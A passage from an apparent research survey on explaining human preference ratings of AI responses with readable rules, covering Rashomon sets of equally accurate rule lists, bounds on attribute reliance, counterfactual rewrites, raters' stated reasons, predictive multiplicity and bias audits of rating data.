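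Linking the distribution to the process behind the data also requires assuming that models with nearly the same error as the true process rely on each input to nearly the same degree. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. The length-and-detail example violates this assumption, as it did Li's similar one.

### Finding every good rule list

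To compute bounds, an analyst has to find the Rashomon set or at least its extremes. Checking every choice of 30 rules from a pool of 100 would take about 900 million years at a billion choices a second, so researchers have designed algorithms that discard large groups of models without checking each one.

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, study rule sets that predict "yes" if any of their rules matches a case and "no" otherwise. They score a rule set S by its error plus a penalty λ for each rule, and they look for every S whose score is at most a threshold θ. Their algorithm starts with the empty set and adds rules in a fixed order. Once a rule set has wrongly predicted "yes" for a case, no further rule can correct the mistake, because any match is enough for a "yes". The quantity

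b(S) = (share of cases wrongly predicted "yes") + λ·|S|

is therefore a lower limit on the score of S and of every larger set built from it. If λ = 0.01 and θ = 0.38, a set of three rules that wrongly predicts "yes" for 36% of cases has b(S) = 0.39. The algorithm can discard it along with everything it could grow into.

Even with this pruning, the Rashomon set may be too large to list. Ciaperoni and colleagues explored sets of up to 100 million models and also developed ways to avoid listing every model. One method randomly divides the possible rule sets into many cells and lists only the good rule sets in a randomly chosen cell. This gives an estimate of how many good rule sets there are and a nearly uniform sample of them.

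A sample is less useful for finding bounds than for estimating averages. Suppose that 1% of good rule lists ignore length. A random sample of 300 good lists would contain none of these about 5% of the time, in which case the analyst would wrongly conclude that every good list relies on length. A sample can disprove that claim by including one good list that ignores length, but it cannot prove it.

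*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds every good rule list up to a set length. A rule list is an ordered list of conditions in which the first one that matches a case decides the prediction, and a default applies if none does. The algorithm builds each list one condition at a time. On records of criminal reoffending, it found all 23,354 lists of length three or less within 15 percentage points of the best one in about 1,000 seconds, while an earlier method found 40 in 6,000 seconds. The default counts towards the length, so these lists contain at most two conditions plus the default.

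Decision trees present a similar problem, since there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four on just 20 yes-or-no inputs. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that finds most of the good ones. It begins with a budget, the highest total of errors and size penalties that a tree may have, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible first split, a fast method builds one reasonably good tree on each side.
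2. If the combined cost of the two trees exceeds the budget, the algorithm discards the split.
3. Otherwise, it searches each side in the same way, using the part of the budget that the other side leaves over. If it finds a cheaper tree on one side, it gives the other side more room.

The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of trees found, whereas earlier algorithms could need exponentially more time for each tree. The algorithm can wrongly discard a split if the fast method builds a poor tree where a better one exists. In experiments, Heile and colleagues regularly recovered almost the whole set. They also proved that a modified version always includes every good tree that is an ordered list, meaning that at least one side of each split leads directly to a prediction.

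None of these researchers applied their algorithms to ratings of text, but the algorithms could probably be used for this. Once a language model has determined each rule's vote on every pair, the votes form an ordinary table, and the algorithms can run on it without the text of the responses. Each rule becomes two yes-or-no inputs, "favours response A" and "favours response B", so 100 rules give 200 inputs. Both inputs are "no" when the rule does not apply.

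The algorithms do not fit rating data perfectly. A rule set that predicts A whenever any rule favours A settles every conflict between rules in A's favour, so relabelling the responses would change its predictions. An ordered list can treat the responses equally by including both directions of each rule, but then a list with two conditions can hold only one rule. Ciaperoni and colleagues' pruning does not carry over to majority votes, because later rules can outvote earlier mistakes. In a majority vote of 30 rules, an algorithm could treat a mistake as permanent only when the wrong side's lead exceeded the number of rules still to be added, so it could usually prune only late in the search.

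The features that Movva and colleagues extract may be easier to use, because their regressions on 32 features are generalised linear models. Donnelly and colleagues say that analysts can already compute the Rashomon set for this class of models.

### Which explanations belong to the set

These algorithms find the models that perform well on the ratings at hand. Some of those models are merely lucky, and some that would do well on all possible ratings narrowly miss the threshold. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by enlarging the tolerance. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, their guarantee adds

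2√(ln(3/δ)/(2n))

to ε, where n is the number of ratings and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 400 ratings and δ = 0.05, the addition is 14 points. If the reference has an error of 35%, the enlarged set would admit models that are right only 51% of the time. With 240,000 ratings, the addition would be 0.6 points. Fisher and colleagues consider intervals of this kind too wide for practical use, and they rely on bootstrap samples in their own analyses.

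Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, construct two sets that bound the true Rashomon set. The inner set contains models that the data confirm as good enough, and the outer set contains all those that the data cannot rule out. At the chosen confidence level, the true set contains the inner set and lies within the outer set for every tolerance at once.

To claim that every good explanation relies on an attribute, the analyst should check the whole outer set, because any model in it might be good. The claim that some good explanation does not rely on the attribute requires an example from the inner set. If the outer set contains such an example but the inner set does not, neither claim is secure.

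Suppose two lists for predicting ratings disagree on 27% of pairs, and one was fixed in advance as the reference. With 400 test pairs, the 95% margin of error for their difference in accuracy is 5.1 points. If the tolerance is two points, the second list would enter the inner set only if it scored at least 3.1 points higher than the reference, and it would leave the outer set only if it scored more than 7.1 points lower. All six of the lists that Clifford and colleagues built for PRISM would therefore stay in the outer set, whichever of them was the reference. With 5,300 pairs, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. A list up to 0.6 points worse than the reference would then enter the inner set, and one more than 3.4 points worse would leave the outer set. Covering many lists at once would require wider margins.

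Cui and Yang prove their guarantee for linear regression with normally distributed errors, not for predictions of this kind. It covers nested candidate models, where the first uses one variable, the second adds another, and so on. They extend it to models that are not nested, but only after converting the variables into components that do not overlap. When attributes are correlated, those components are generally mixtures of attributes. An analyst could learn which mixtures of length and detail belong in a good model without learning whether length alone would be enough.

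An analyst may be unsure which class of models to use, as well as which model within it. *Model Class Selection* (Cecil and Mentch, 2025) presents a way to test which of several classes contain a model that performs as well as the best from any class. In one version, an analyst fits a model from each class to part of the data, compares the models on the rest, and rejects a class if its model does worse than another's by more than the tolerance and sampling error allow. This could show whether short rule lists can predict ratings as well as a reward model. The test might well reject the class of readable explanations on HH-RLHF, where the readable features of Movva and colleagues fell far short of a reward model. Bounds over that class would then describe the best readable explanations but leave out much of what is predictable about the raters. The test assumes that the fitted model comes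 close to the best in its class. This is doubtful for rule lists, because a language model that proposes poor rules can make the whole class look worse than it is.

### How close counts as good

One objection to reporting bounds is that the tolerance is arbitrary and can determine the conclusion. Suppose raters had chosen the more detailed response in nine of the ten pairs on which the length and detail rules disagree. The detail rule would be 69% accurate and the length rule 61%. At ε = 0.05, only the detail rule is good enough. Its reliance on detail is 0.50/0.31, or 1.61, so the analyst reports that detail matters. At ε = 0.10, the length rule is also good enough, so the minimum reliance on detail falls to 1 and the analyst can no longer report that detail matters.

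*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) allows the tolerance to be either a fixed amount or a percentage of the reference model's error. A tolerance of 5% of the error is 1.75 percentage points when the reference model is wrong on 35% of cases, but only half a point when it is wrong on 10%. A percentage tolerance is therefore wider when ratings are noisy, even though noise already brings explanations closer together in accuracy.

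An analyst can avoid much of this problem by reporting the tolerance at which each claim fails. In the modified example, "detail matters" holds for any ε below 0.08. In the original one, scrambling both attributes leaves any model built from them with an error of 0.50, so its joint reliance is at least

0.50/(0.35 + ε)

This stays above 1 until ε reaches 0.15, when a coin toss would count as a good explanation. Readers can then apply their own standard. Fisher and colleagues' procedure for linear models supports this reporting because it produces bounds on reliance for every tolerance.

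An analyst who has to choose a single tolerance should base it on the purpose of the analysis. Cecil and Mentch treat the tolerance as the improvement in accuracy that a user would consider worthwhile. This suits a developer who wants to predict ratings and would not change anything to gain two points, but it suits an analyst of raters' motives less well. If one rule is consistently one point more accurate than another across 240,000 ratings, the gap is evidence about the raters, even if it has no practical value for prediction. For that analyst, the tolerance should shrink as the sample grows, but it should still allow for the annotator's errors in applying the rules.

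### When the bounds are wide

Bounds can also be too wide to use. A reliance on length of between 1 and 1.43 covers everything from a rule that ignores length to one that uses nothing else, which tells a developer little about whether to correct for length. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) instead see the Rashomon effect as Rudin and colleagues do, as an opportunity to pick from a large set of good models one with other merits, such as fairness or robustness.

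The two positions serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who needs a model to use has to pick one, and can pick it for convenience. But convenience is not evidence of what raters responded to, so it can't justify a claim about them. When the good explanations give a wide range, reporting that range correctly shows how little the ratings establish. Publishing only one explanation would hide that uncertainty.

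An analyst can often get narrower bounds by asking a broader question. In the example, the separate bounds on length and detail are uninformative, but the bounds on the two together are informative. In a real dataset, an analyst might group length, detail, headings and lists as "elaborateness" and compare it with a group for politeness. Broader groups give a less specific answer, and if they are large enough, the analyst will learn only that something about the responses matters. The analyst should define the groups before seeing which of them give strong results.

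Fisher and colleagues' methods can bound any property of the good models, not only reliance. One such property is the range of their predictions for a particular case. A developer could check how much good explanations differ in the predicted effect of refusing a request. If they all predict a large fall in the win rate, the developer can act on that without knowing which explanation is correct.

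### Rules that nobody proposed

The most serious objection is that the bounds cover only the explanations included in the search. Ciaperoni and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the candidate rules, and Mata and colleagues start from a fixed vocabulary of conditions. This restriction is mild for tabular data, because a standard algorithm can list every combination of inputs that occurs often enough. No such procedure exists for English sentences, so the pool contains whatever explanations the discoverer happened to propose.

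A computed range can be too narrow if the discoverer misses a good rule. If it proposes "prefer the longer response" and never thinks of detail, the only good rule has a reliance on length of 1.43, so both bounds equal 1.43 and the analyst reports that length is essential. Adding the detail rule lowers the minimum to 1. The claim that length or detail matters could fail in the same way. If somebody proposed "prefer the more complete response" and it also matched 65 of the 100 ratings, scrambling length and detail would not affect it, and the minimum for the two together would also fall to 1. With a fixed reference and tolerance, adding rules can widen the range but never narrow it.

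The range of importance also depends on the kinds of model searched. Ewald and colleagues compared good models from several classes on the same data and found that an input's importance could vary substantially between classes. For ratings, a search restricted to small decision trees would leave out majority votes among many rules, so the range could make a few dominant rules seem indispensable. The range also depends on the annotator, because a table of votes records how one language model applied the rules, and another might apply them differently.

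An analyst can reduce the problem by pooling rules from several discoverers, repeating the analysis with different annotators and executors, and recording how the range changes with each addition. If a minimum stays well above 1 after the fifth discoverer adds its rules, the claim is more credible than it was after the first, but it is still unproven because language models may all miss the same rules. High accuracy also does not show that a pool is complete, because a list that matches the best reward model may still have an equally accurate alternative that nobody has written down.

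An incomplete pool weakens some conclusions more than others. One good list that omits length is enough to show that accurate prediction does not require length, and no later discovery can overturn that. Agreement among all the lists is weaker evidence, because a newly proposed rule could lead to a good list that disagrees.

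## The case for seeking evidence beyond the ratings

Bounds show what the ratings leave undecided, but an analyst can sometimes settle it by collecting new evidence. On this view, a tie between two rule lists is a reason to run an experiment. The analyst can edit responses and see whether people's choices change, ask raters why they chose as they did, or show them pairs on which the tied lists make opposite predictions. Each method takes people's time, so the case for using it depends on how much its evidence can establish.

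### Editing a response and scoring it again

A counterfactual rewrite is a response edited to add or remove one attribute while changing as little else as possible. If people choose the edited version more or less often than the original, the edit caused the difference. This is direct evidence that the attribute influences choices, which a match with past ratings cannot provide.

What a rewrite should leave unchanged depends on what the analyst wants to learn. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual as the answer that would have resulted if one attribute had been different, including any effects of that attribute on the others. Adding detail normally makes an answer longer, so under this definition the ideal rewrite would be longer too. An analyst who wants to know whether detail matters apart from length needs a rewrite that adds detail but keeps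 the word count fixed. The paper treats ideal counterfactuals of text as intractable and uses language models to approximate them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such rewrites to test explanations of reward models. It starts with two responses to the same prompt that a reward model has scored.

1. A language model, the explainer, proposes rules that might account for the difference in score.
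2. A second model checks that the higher-scored response follows the rule more clearly than the lower-scored one, and picks out the phrases that show this.
3. A model edits the lower-scored response to follow the rule and the higher-scored response to stop following it, changing as little else as it can.
4. The reward model scores both edited versions. The rule passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

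He and colleagues also measured how well each rule predicts the reward model's preference. They gave a language model the rule and the two responses, and it picked the response the rule favoured. The table shows results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on 300 pairs with three rules each.

| Source of the rules | Predicts the preference | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both checks |
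|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of attributes | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own rules | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the results of rewrites | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The first two explainers predict the reward model's preferences equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not distinguish them. But their rules pass both checks at very different rates, and with about 900 rules each, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

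Part of the gap may come from how the rules are written. Of the rules that passed when added, 77% of those from the fixed list and 78% of those GPT-4o wrote also passed when removed. The explainers therefore differ mainly in how many of their rules pass the first check. The fixed list contains broad attributes such as correctness and clarity, and a language-model judge gave these explanations 0.49 out of 2 for describing the direction of the difference, compared with 1.23 for GPT-4o's rules. Some fixed-list rules may have failed because they were too vague to guide an edit, which is a flaw but doesn't show that they were wrong about the cause.

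The checks are also lenient, because any movement in the right direction counts. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of rules would pass both checks. Passing both once is therefore weak evidence, so an analyst should repeat the edit on many pairs and measure the size of the effect.

He and colleagues trained the third explainer to prefer rules that had passed both checks over plausible rules that had not. This raised the share of its rules that passed both from 32.3% to 48.4% on new pairs, and raised predictive accuracy from 73.6% to 91.6%. More than half of its rules still failed at least one check.

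All these scores came from a reward model, which is appropriate for He and colleagues because they aim to explain reward models. But the results don't show what would change a person's choice.

### Editing a response and asking people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both people and reward models on pairs of edited responses. GPT-4o rewrote responses to increase one of five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were paid online workers, but three of the researchers judged the pairs on vagueness because the questions were technical, so those results deserve less weight.

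People chose the longer response in 33.7% of the pairs with a clear majority, and the response with more jargon in 20.9%. About 90 pairs per attribute had a clear majority, so the margins of error are roughly ten and eight points, and people clearly disliked both added length and added jargon. Four reward models chose the longer response 60.1% of the time on average, and the one with more jargon 47.5%. A rule favouring length could therefore pass He and colleagues' checks with one of these reward models and still be wrong about people. The reward models chose responses with list formatting 89.5% of the time, which was similar to people's preference.

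The result for jargon shows that an attribute can predict people's choices without causing them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ratings from the data used to train these reward models. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, so "Prefer the response with more jargon" would predict those ratings slightly better than guessing. Yet adding jargon to a response made people much less likely to choose it. One plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses tends to accompany expertise, which raters like. The prompts and the people also differed between the two sets of pairs, so adding jargon may not account for the whole reversal. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two responses.

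### Side effects of rewriting

Rewriting an answer to change one feature usually changes others too. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with an answer about exercise. The short version lists three benefits. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, which makes it more detailed and more technical.

The examples from He and colleagues have the same problem. One uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" to test a rule that favours answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response was muddled, suggesting that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. The edited response began by plainly stating that cattle cannot fly, and the reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Either the directness or the clearer correct answer may have raised the score.

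The rewriting model may also leave traces of its own style on everything it edits. *RATE* (2024) presents a correction that uses a second rewrite to take the attribute out again. Suppose that the attribute changes a response's score by τ and that the model's rewording changes it by δ. Then

rewrite − original = τ + δ

rewrite − rewrite of the rewrite = (τ + δ) − δ = τ

The second comparison removes the effect of rewording because the model has reworded both responses. In *RATE*'s experiments, the two comparisons gave significantly different estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this correction to make the pairs they showed to people.

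The correction works only if both responses have the same side effects. For example, a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer. If it keeps them when it shortens the answer again, both versions contain the facts and their effects cancel out. If it removes them, their effect can't be separated from the effect of length.

He and colleagues' two checks offer some protection too. An edit that raises the score whatever its content helps a rule pass the first check but makes the second harder to pass. The checks offer no protection when adding text adds something useful and deleting text removes it. Two language models rated the quality of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of those models had written them.

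An analyst can also check an edit for side effects by having the annotator apply every rule in the pool to the response before and after the edit. If an edit meant to change length also changes the votes of rules about accuracy or tone, the analyst should discard that edit or ask for a new one.

### What raters write about their choices

Raters can also explain their choices. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset that includes raters' written reasons. A user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely ask what it means. The rater preferred the longer one, which names the two words it could not interpret. A language model given only the choice might reasonably propose a rule favouring detail. But the rater had objected to the other response's tone, which seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive because the response asked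 the user to rephrase in English.

Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences*, builds half of its ten-rule list from such reasons. A language model turns each reason into one or more general rules. The method then clusters and tests these rules much as Inverse Constitutional AI does, except that it summarises the five most central rules in each cluster instead of drawing one at random. The other half of the list comes from statements about how AI should behave that PRISM participants wrote before they rated anything.

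In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred this list to one from Inverse Constitutional AI for their own use. That preference disappeared when another 50 people judged the rules one at a time. The only significant difference was on fairness, and it favoured Inverse Constitutional AI.

These results are weak evidence on whether raters' reasons lead to a truer explanation. The winning list includes rules about harmful information and impartiality, while the other is mostly about style and completeness. All 70 written answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the winning list, so much of its lead may come from the PRISM statements, which do not explain any rating. The survey also measured approval, so a more relevant test would set aside some of the raters' reasons and check which list matches them more often. *Beyond Preferences* accepts that several lists could still explain the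 same ratings equally well.

Movva and colleagues came closer to such a test with the comparison described earlier, in which 60.4% of 5,000 explanations from raters matched an active feature, while 33.3% matched a random inactive one. If a third of the unrelated explanations match by luck, about 41% of all the explanations truly correspond to an active feature. The matches were spread across all the features, each of which matched between 32 and 866 explanations.

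However, the comparison with inactive features is a lenient test. The two responses hardly differ on those features, so anyone describing how the responses differ would tend to mention active ones, even someone who preferred the other response. The gap therefore shows that raters wrote about real differences between the responses. To learn whether those differences affected the choice, an analyst could check whether explanations match active features that favour the chosen response more often than active features that favour the rejected one.

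### Whether people know their own reasons

Movva and colleagues cite a well-known objection to this kind of evidence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people offer plausible theories about what usually influences such a choice. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason.

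The way researchers ask for reasons can make this worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants that they could not accept submissions without detailed justifications, so a participant who had chosen on a vague impression would have had to come up with a detailed one.

In the influential paper *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what they are asked and when. People can often report what they were paying attention to during a task or just after it, but they are less reliable when explaining causes or describing their general habits. For ratings, this suggests asking people what they noticed about each response immediately after they choose, rather than asking later what they value in an answer.

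Another reply is that raters' reasons can be useful even if some are wrong. A rater's own report is the most direct evidence available of what the rater had in mind. It also provides a hypothesis about what influenced the choice, which an analyst can test by editing responses. If raters often mention a dismissive tone, for example, the analyst can soften the tone of some responses and see whether people choose them more often. Raters may also mention something that no discoverer proposed, which would help fill gaps in the pool of rules on which bounds depend.

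Nisbett and Wilson's research also suggests a way to measure how much the reports add. They compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses and found them similar. An analyst could show new people a pair and the rater's choice, ask them to guess the reason, and test whether the rater's own explanation predicts that rater's later choices better than the guesses do. If it does not, a language model could have made up most of what the raters' reports contain.

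### Pairs on which rival rules disagree

To compare two particular rules, an analyst can show people only pairs on which the rules disagree. For length and detail, one response would be long and vague and the other short and detailed. Every choice then favours one rule over the other. If people choose the response that one rule favours in a share w of such pairs, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an even split is about

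n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))/(w − 0.5))²

| Share of pairs won by the better rule | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

If detail wins 65% of the time, 85 pairs are enough. Only a tenth of ordinary pairs separate these rules, so the same test would take about 900 of them.

In the original example of 100 ratings, the pairs on which the rules agreed fixed the sum of their regression coefficients at 0.69, but the other pairs were evenly split. Suppose detail wins 65% of the time in new pairs on which the rules disagree. The difference between the coefficients would then be ln(65/35), or 0.62, which gives 0.66 for detail and 0.04 for length. An analyst could conclude that detail accounts for nearly all the apparent effect of length, provided people weigh the two attributes the same way in both sets of pairs.

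*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and lawyers chose between pairs of answers. The better answer won 66.9% of the time. But it was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the longer answer" made different predictions on only about 11 of 1,530 pairs. The size of the length gap did not help to separate the two rules. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, and these similar rates might have led an analyst to dismiss length as a factor.

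Yang and colleagues then reversed which answer was longer. They kept each top-quality answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer by as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. The top-quality answer had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

To separate the two influences, Yang and colleagues assume that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length,

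before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0. About two-thirds of the original advantage is therefore associated with length. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for length and 0.7 to 13.2 for quality, but both exclude zero, so neither rule accounts for the choices by itself. As Yang and colleagues point out, the longer versions may also contain more useful analysis, in which case some of what the calculation attributes to length is really substance.

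An analyst can also obtain such pairs without rewriting, by generating many ordinary responses, having the annotator apply both rules, and sending raters only the pairs on which the rules disagree. If the rules disagree on a tenth of pairs, finding 85 means screening about 850, but language models do the screening and people rate only the 85. This avoids the side effects of editing, although the selected responses may still differ in other ways.

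The annotator's mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test. If the annotator mixes up which response each rule favours in a fifth of the pairs, a true win rate of 65% will be measured as 59%, and the number of pairs needed will rise from 85 to about 240. With so few pairs, people can check the labels by hand.

Even if the new ratings clearly favor detail over length as the explanation, a third rule such as "prefer the more complete response" may explain the same choices, and testing it would take another set of pairs. Long, vague answers may also be rare in practice, and people may judge unusual responses differently. The new raters may have different tastes from the original ones, which is a reason to bring back the same people where possible, as Yang and colleagues did.

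### Whether language models propose such tests

An analyst who uses language models to propose rules might also rely on them to think of the pair that would separate two rules. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether models look for evidence against their own guesses, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, then repeatedly guesses the rule and proposes three more numbers to find out whether they fit. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers. A player who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that they fit, which is true under both rules.

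Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models on 80 games with various hidden rules. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 11 versions. Every version mostly proposed numbers that fitted its current guess at the rule. Only 12% to 42% of a version's tests used numbers that did not fit, and versions that ran more of these tests tended to find the hidden rule more often. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but the share of its tests that went against its guess fell from 33% to 12%.

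Simple instructions helped the six versions with extended reasoning. One was to take the last test and change one property to its opposite, and another was to keep track of two complementary rules at once. These prompts raised the six versions' average success rate from 42% to 56%. The effect on the other five versions was mixed.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite Klayman and Ha (1987), who pointed out that a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the guess is too broad. If the hidden rule is "even numbers rising by two" and the guess is "increasing numbers", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so trying it exposes the mistake. A test can separate rival rules only if they predict different results. Pairing a long, detailed response with a short, vague one therefore cannot show whether people prefer length or detail, whichever response they choose.

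These experiments used number rules, and the strongest model in them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the hidden rule in 73% of games without special instructions. Newer models may do better, and designing pairs of responses is a different task. But the analyst can prompt the discoverer to name the most plausible rival to each rule and write a pair of responses for which the two rules make different predictions, instead of relying on the model to do this unprompted. The annotator can then confirm that the predictions differ before anyone is paid to rate the pair.

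## Does it matter which explanation is used?

Separating rival explanations is worth the time and money only if the choice between them has consequences. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a Rashomon set matters only where picking a different model from it would change a real outcome. Reporting a single explanation is harmless when every tied explanation would lead to the same action. When the actions differ, the three views have different consequences. An analyst who reports bounds would recommend only what all the good explanations support, while one who wants more evidence would run an experiment before acting. Whether the choice matters can depend on whether the explanation is used to predict new ratings, audit for bias, relabel data or guide training.

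### Predicting new ratings

Two equally accurate rule lists can make opposite predictions for most pairs of responses. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so if each list has an error rate of e and both are wrong together on a share s of pairs, they disagree on

2(e − s)

of all pairs. The maximum is 2e, when the lists never make the same mistake. At 65% accuracy, that is 70%: each list alone is right on 35% of pairs, and both are right on the remaining 30%.

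Models that perform almost equally well can make conflicting predictions for individual cases, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls predictive multiplicity. The paper measures it by discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the best one, and ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the best one. It proves that if the best model's error rate is e, a model whose error rate is within ε of that can disagree with it on at most 2e + ε of cases. In the paper's simplest example, four classifiers are each wrong on a different 25 of 100 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, the most that their error rate allows, and every point gets a wrong prediction from one of the four. On the COMPAS records of criminal reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate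 than the best one reversed the predictions for over 17% of people, and ambiguity was 44%.

The maximum average disagreement between pairs of lists is somewhat lower in a larger group. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the limit by counting how many models are wrong on each case. If six lists are each 65% accurate, an average of 2.1 are wrong about each rating. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across ratings, with two lists wrong on 90% of ratings and three wrong on the other 10%. Of the 15 possible pairs of lists, eight disagree when two lists are wrong, and nine disagree when three are. The average disagreement is therefore at most (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9)/15, or 54%.

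| Accuracy of each list | Most that two lists can disagree | Highest average among six lists | Average if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 54% | 46% |
| 75% | 50% | 43% | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Actual disagreement can be far lower than the worst case. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They built a dataset of 17,542 releases, searched for simple scoring models that add up whole-number points for each risk factor, and found 78 with similar accuracy on the training data. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The ten models the search started from were 64.6% accurate on average, close to a typical rule list. For 78 models with that accuracy, the worst-case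 calculation guarantees only 54% agreement.

The 78 models made similar predictions even though they gave very different weights to the risk factors. They agreed because they mostly made mistakes about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that it also helped to require that no model lower a person's score for having an additional risk factor and that every model have similar error rates across groups. Their results look much milder than those for COMPAS, but Marx and colleagues searched for the competing model that disagreed most with the best one, while Singh and Castillo averaged over the models their search happened to find. Another good model might still reverse the prediction for someone on whom all 78 agreed.

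*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three properties of a Rashomon set: how many good models it contains, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different inputs. The RisCanvi models make similar predictions but rely on very different inputs. If tied rule lists are like the RisCanvi models, an analyst can use any of the lists to predict ratings but cannot trust any of them to explain the ratings. Rule lists probably share many mistakes, but the closest measurement is of two executors applying the same list, and they disagreed on about 27% of pairs.

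An analyst can measure disagreement between lists without collecting any ratings, by applying the lists to new pairs and comparing their predictions. A few lists may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models could closely match the ambiguity of a set of about two million decision trees, if the small set was diverse. For ratings, a diverse set would mean varying the discoverer and the sample of ratings as well as the random seed.

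Disagreements on individual pairs may cancel out when averaged. Suppose a developer uses predicted ratings to compare two language models, and two tied lists disagree on 20% of pairs. Both lists give the same win rate if each favours the first model in half of those disagreements, but the win rates differ by 20 points if one list favours the same model every time. A list that rewards length and one that rewards detail could differ in this way if one of the models pads its answers.

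Some disagreements can be removed after the models are built. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct labels that no good model can predict, use validation data to fix models that are biased in a particular region, and adjust pairs of models that disagree there. Correcting labels is risky for ratings, because a rating that no good list predicts may be a mistake or may come from a rater with unusual tastes, in which case correcting it would erase evidence of those tastes.

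### Auditing for bias

For an audit, the content of the list matters more than its predictive accuracy, because a developer can only act on a bias that the list names. Lists with nearly equal accuracy can differ in which biases they name.

For example, the strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in the Arena ratings was against refusals, but none of the rules that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from the same data captured the raters' preference for unsafe responses. A developer who had only those rules would have had no reason to look for a safety problem. The researchers compared the two methods by counting significant rules, so it is unclear whether the two sets of rules would predict the ratings equally well.

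A simple calculation suggests that two lists of rules could appear equally accurate even if only one includes a rule against refusals. The refusal feature appears in 16% of Arena pairs and lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, so a rule against refusals would be right on about 65.5% of those pairs. If the other rules in a list were right on only half of those pairs, leaving this rule out would reduce overall accuracy by 0.16 × 15.5, or about 2.5 points. A test on 400 pairs would probably fail to detect that difference. If the other rules were right on 60% of those pairs, the loss would be less than one point.

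Rules about rare but serious problems are the easiest to leave out without visibly lowering accuracy. Relying on any one of the tied lists is therefore unsafe for an audit, which is another reason to pool the rules from several runs.

### Relabelling data

Movva and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer acts on an explanation. They took the Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and confirmed that one response in these pairs correctly refuses a toxic request while the other often supplies unsafe content. Raters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these ratings, trained a small reward model on the altered data, and compared it with one trained on the original data.

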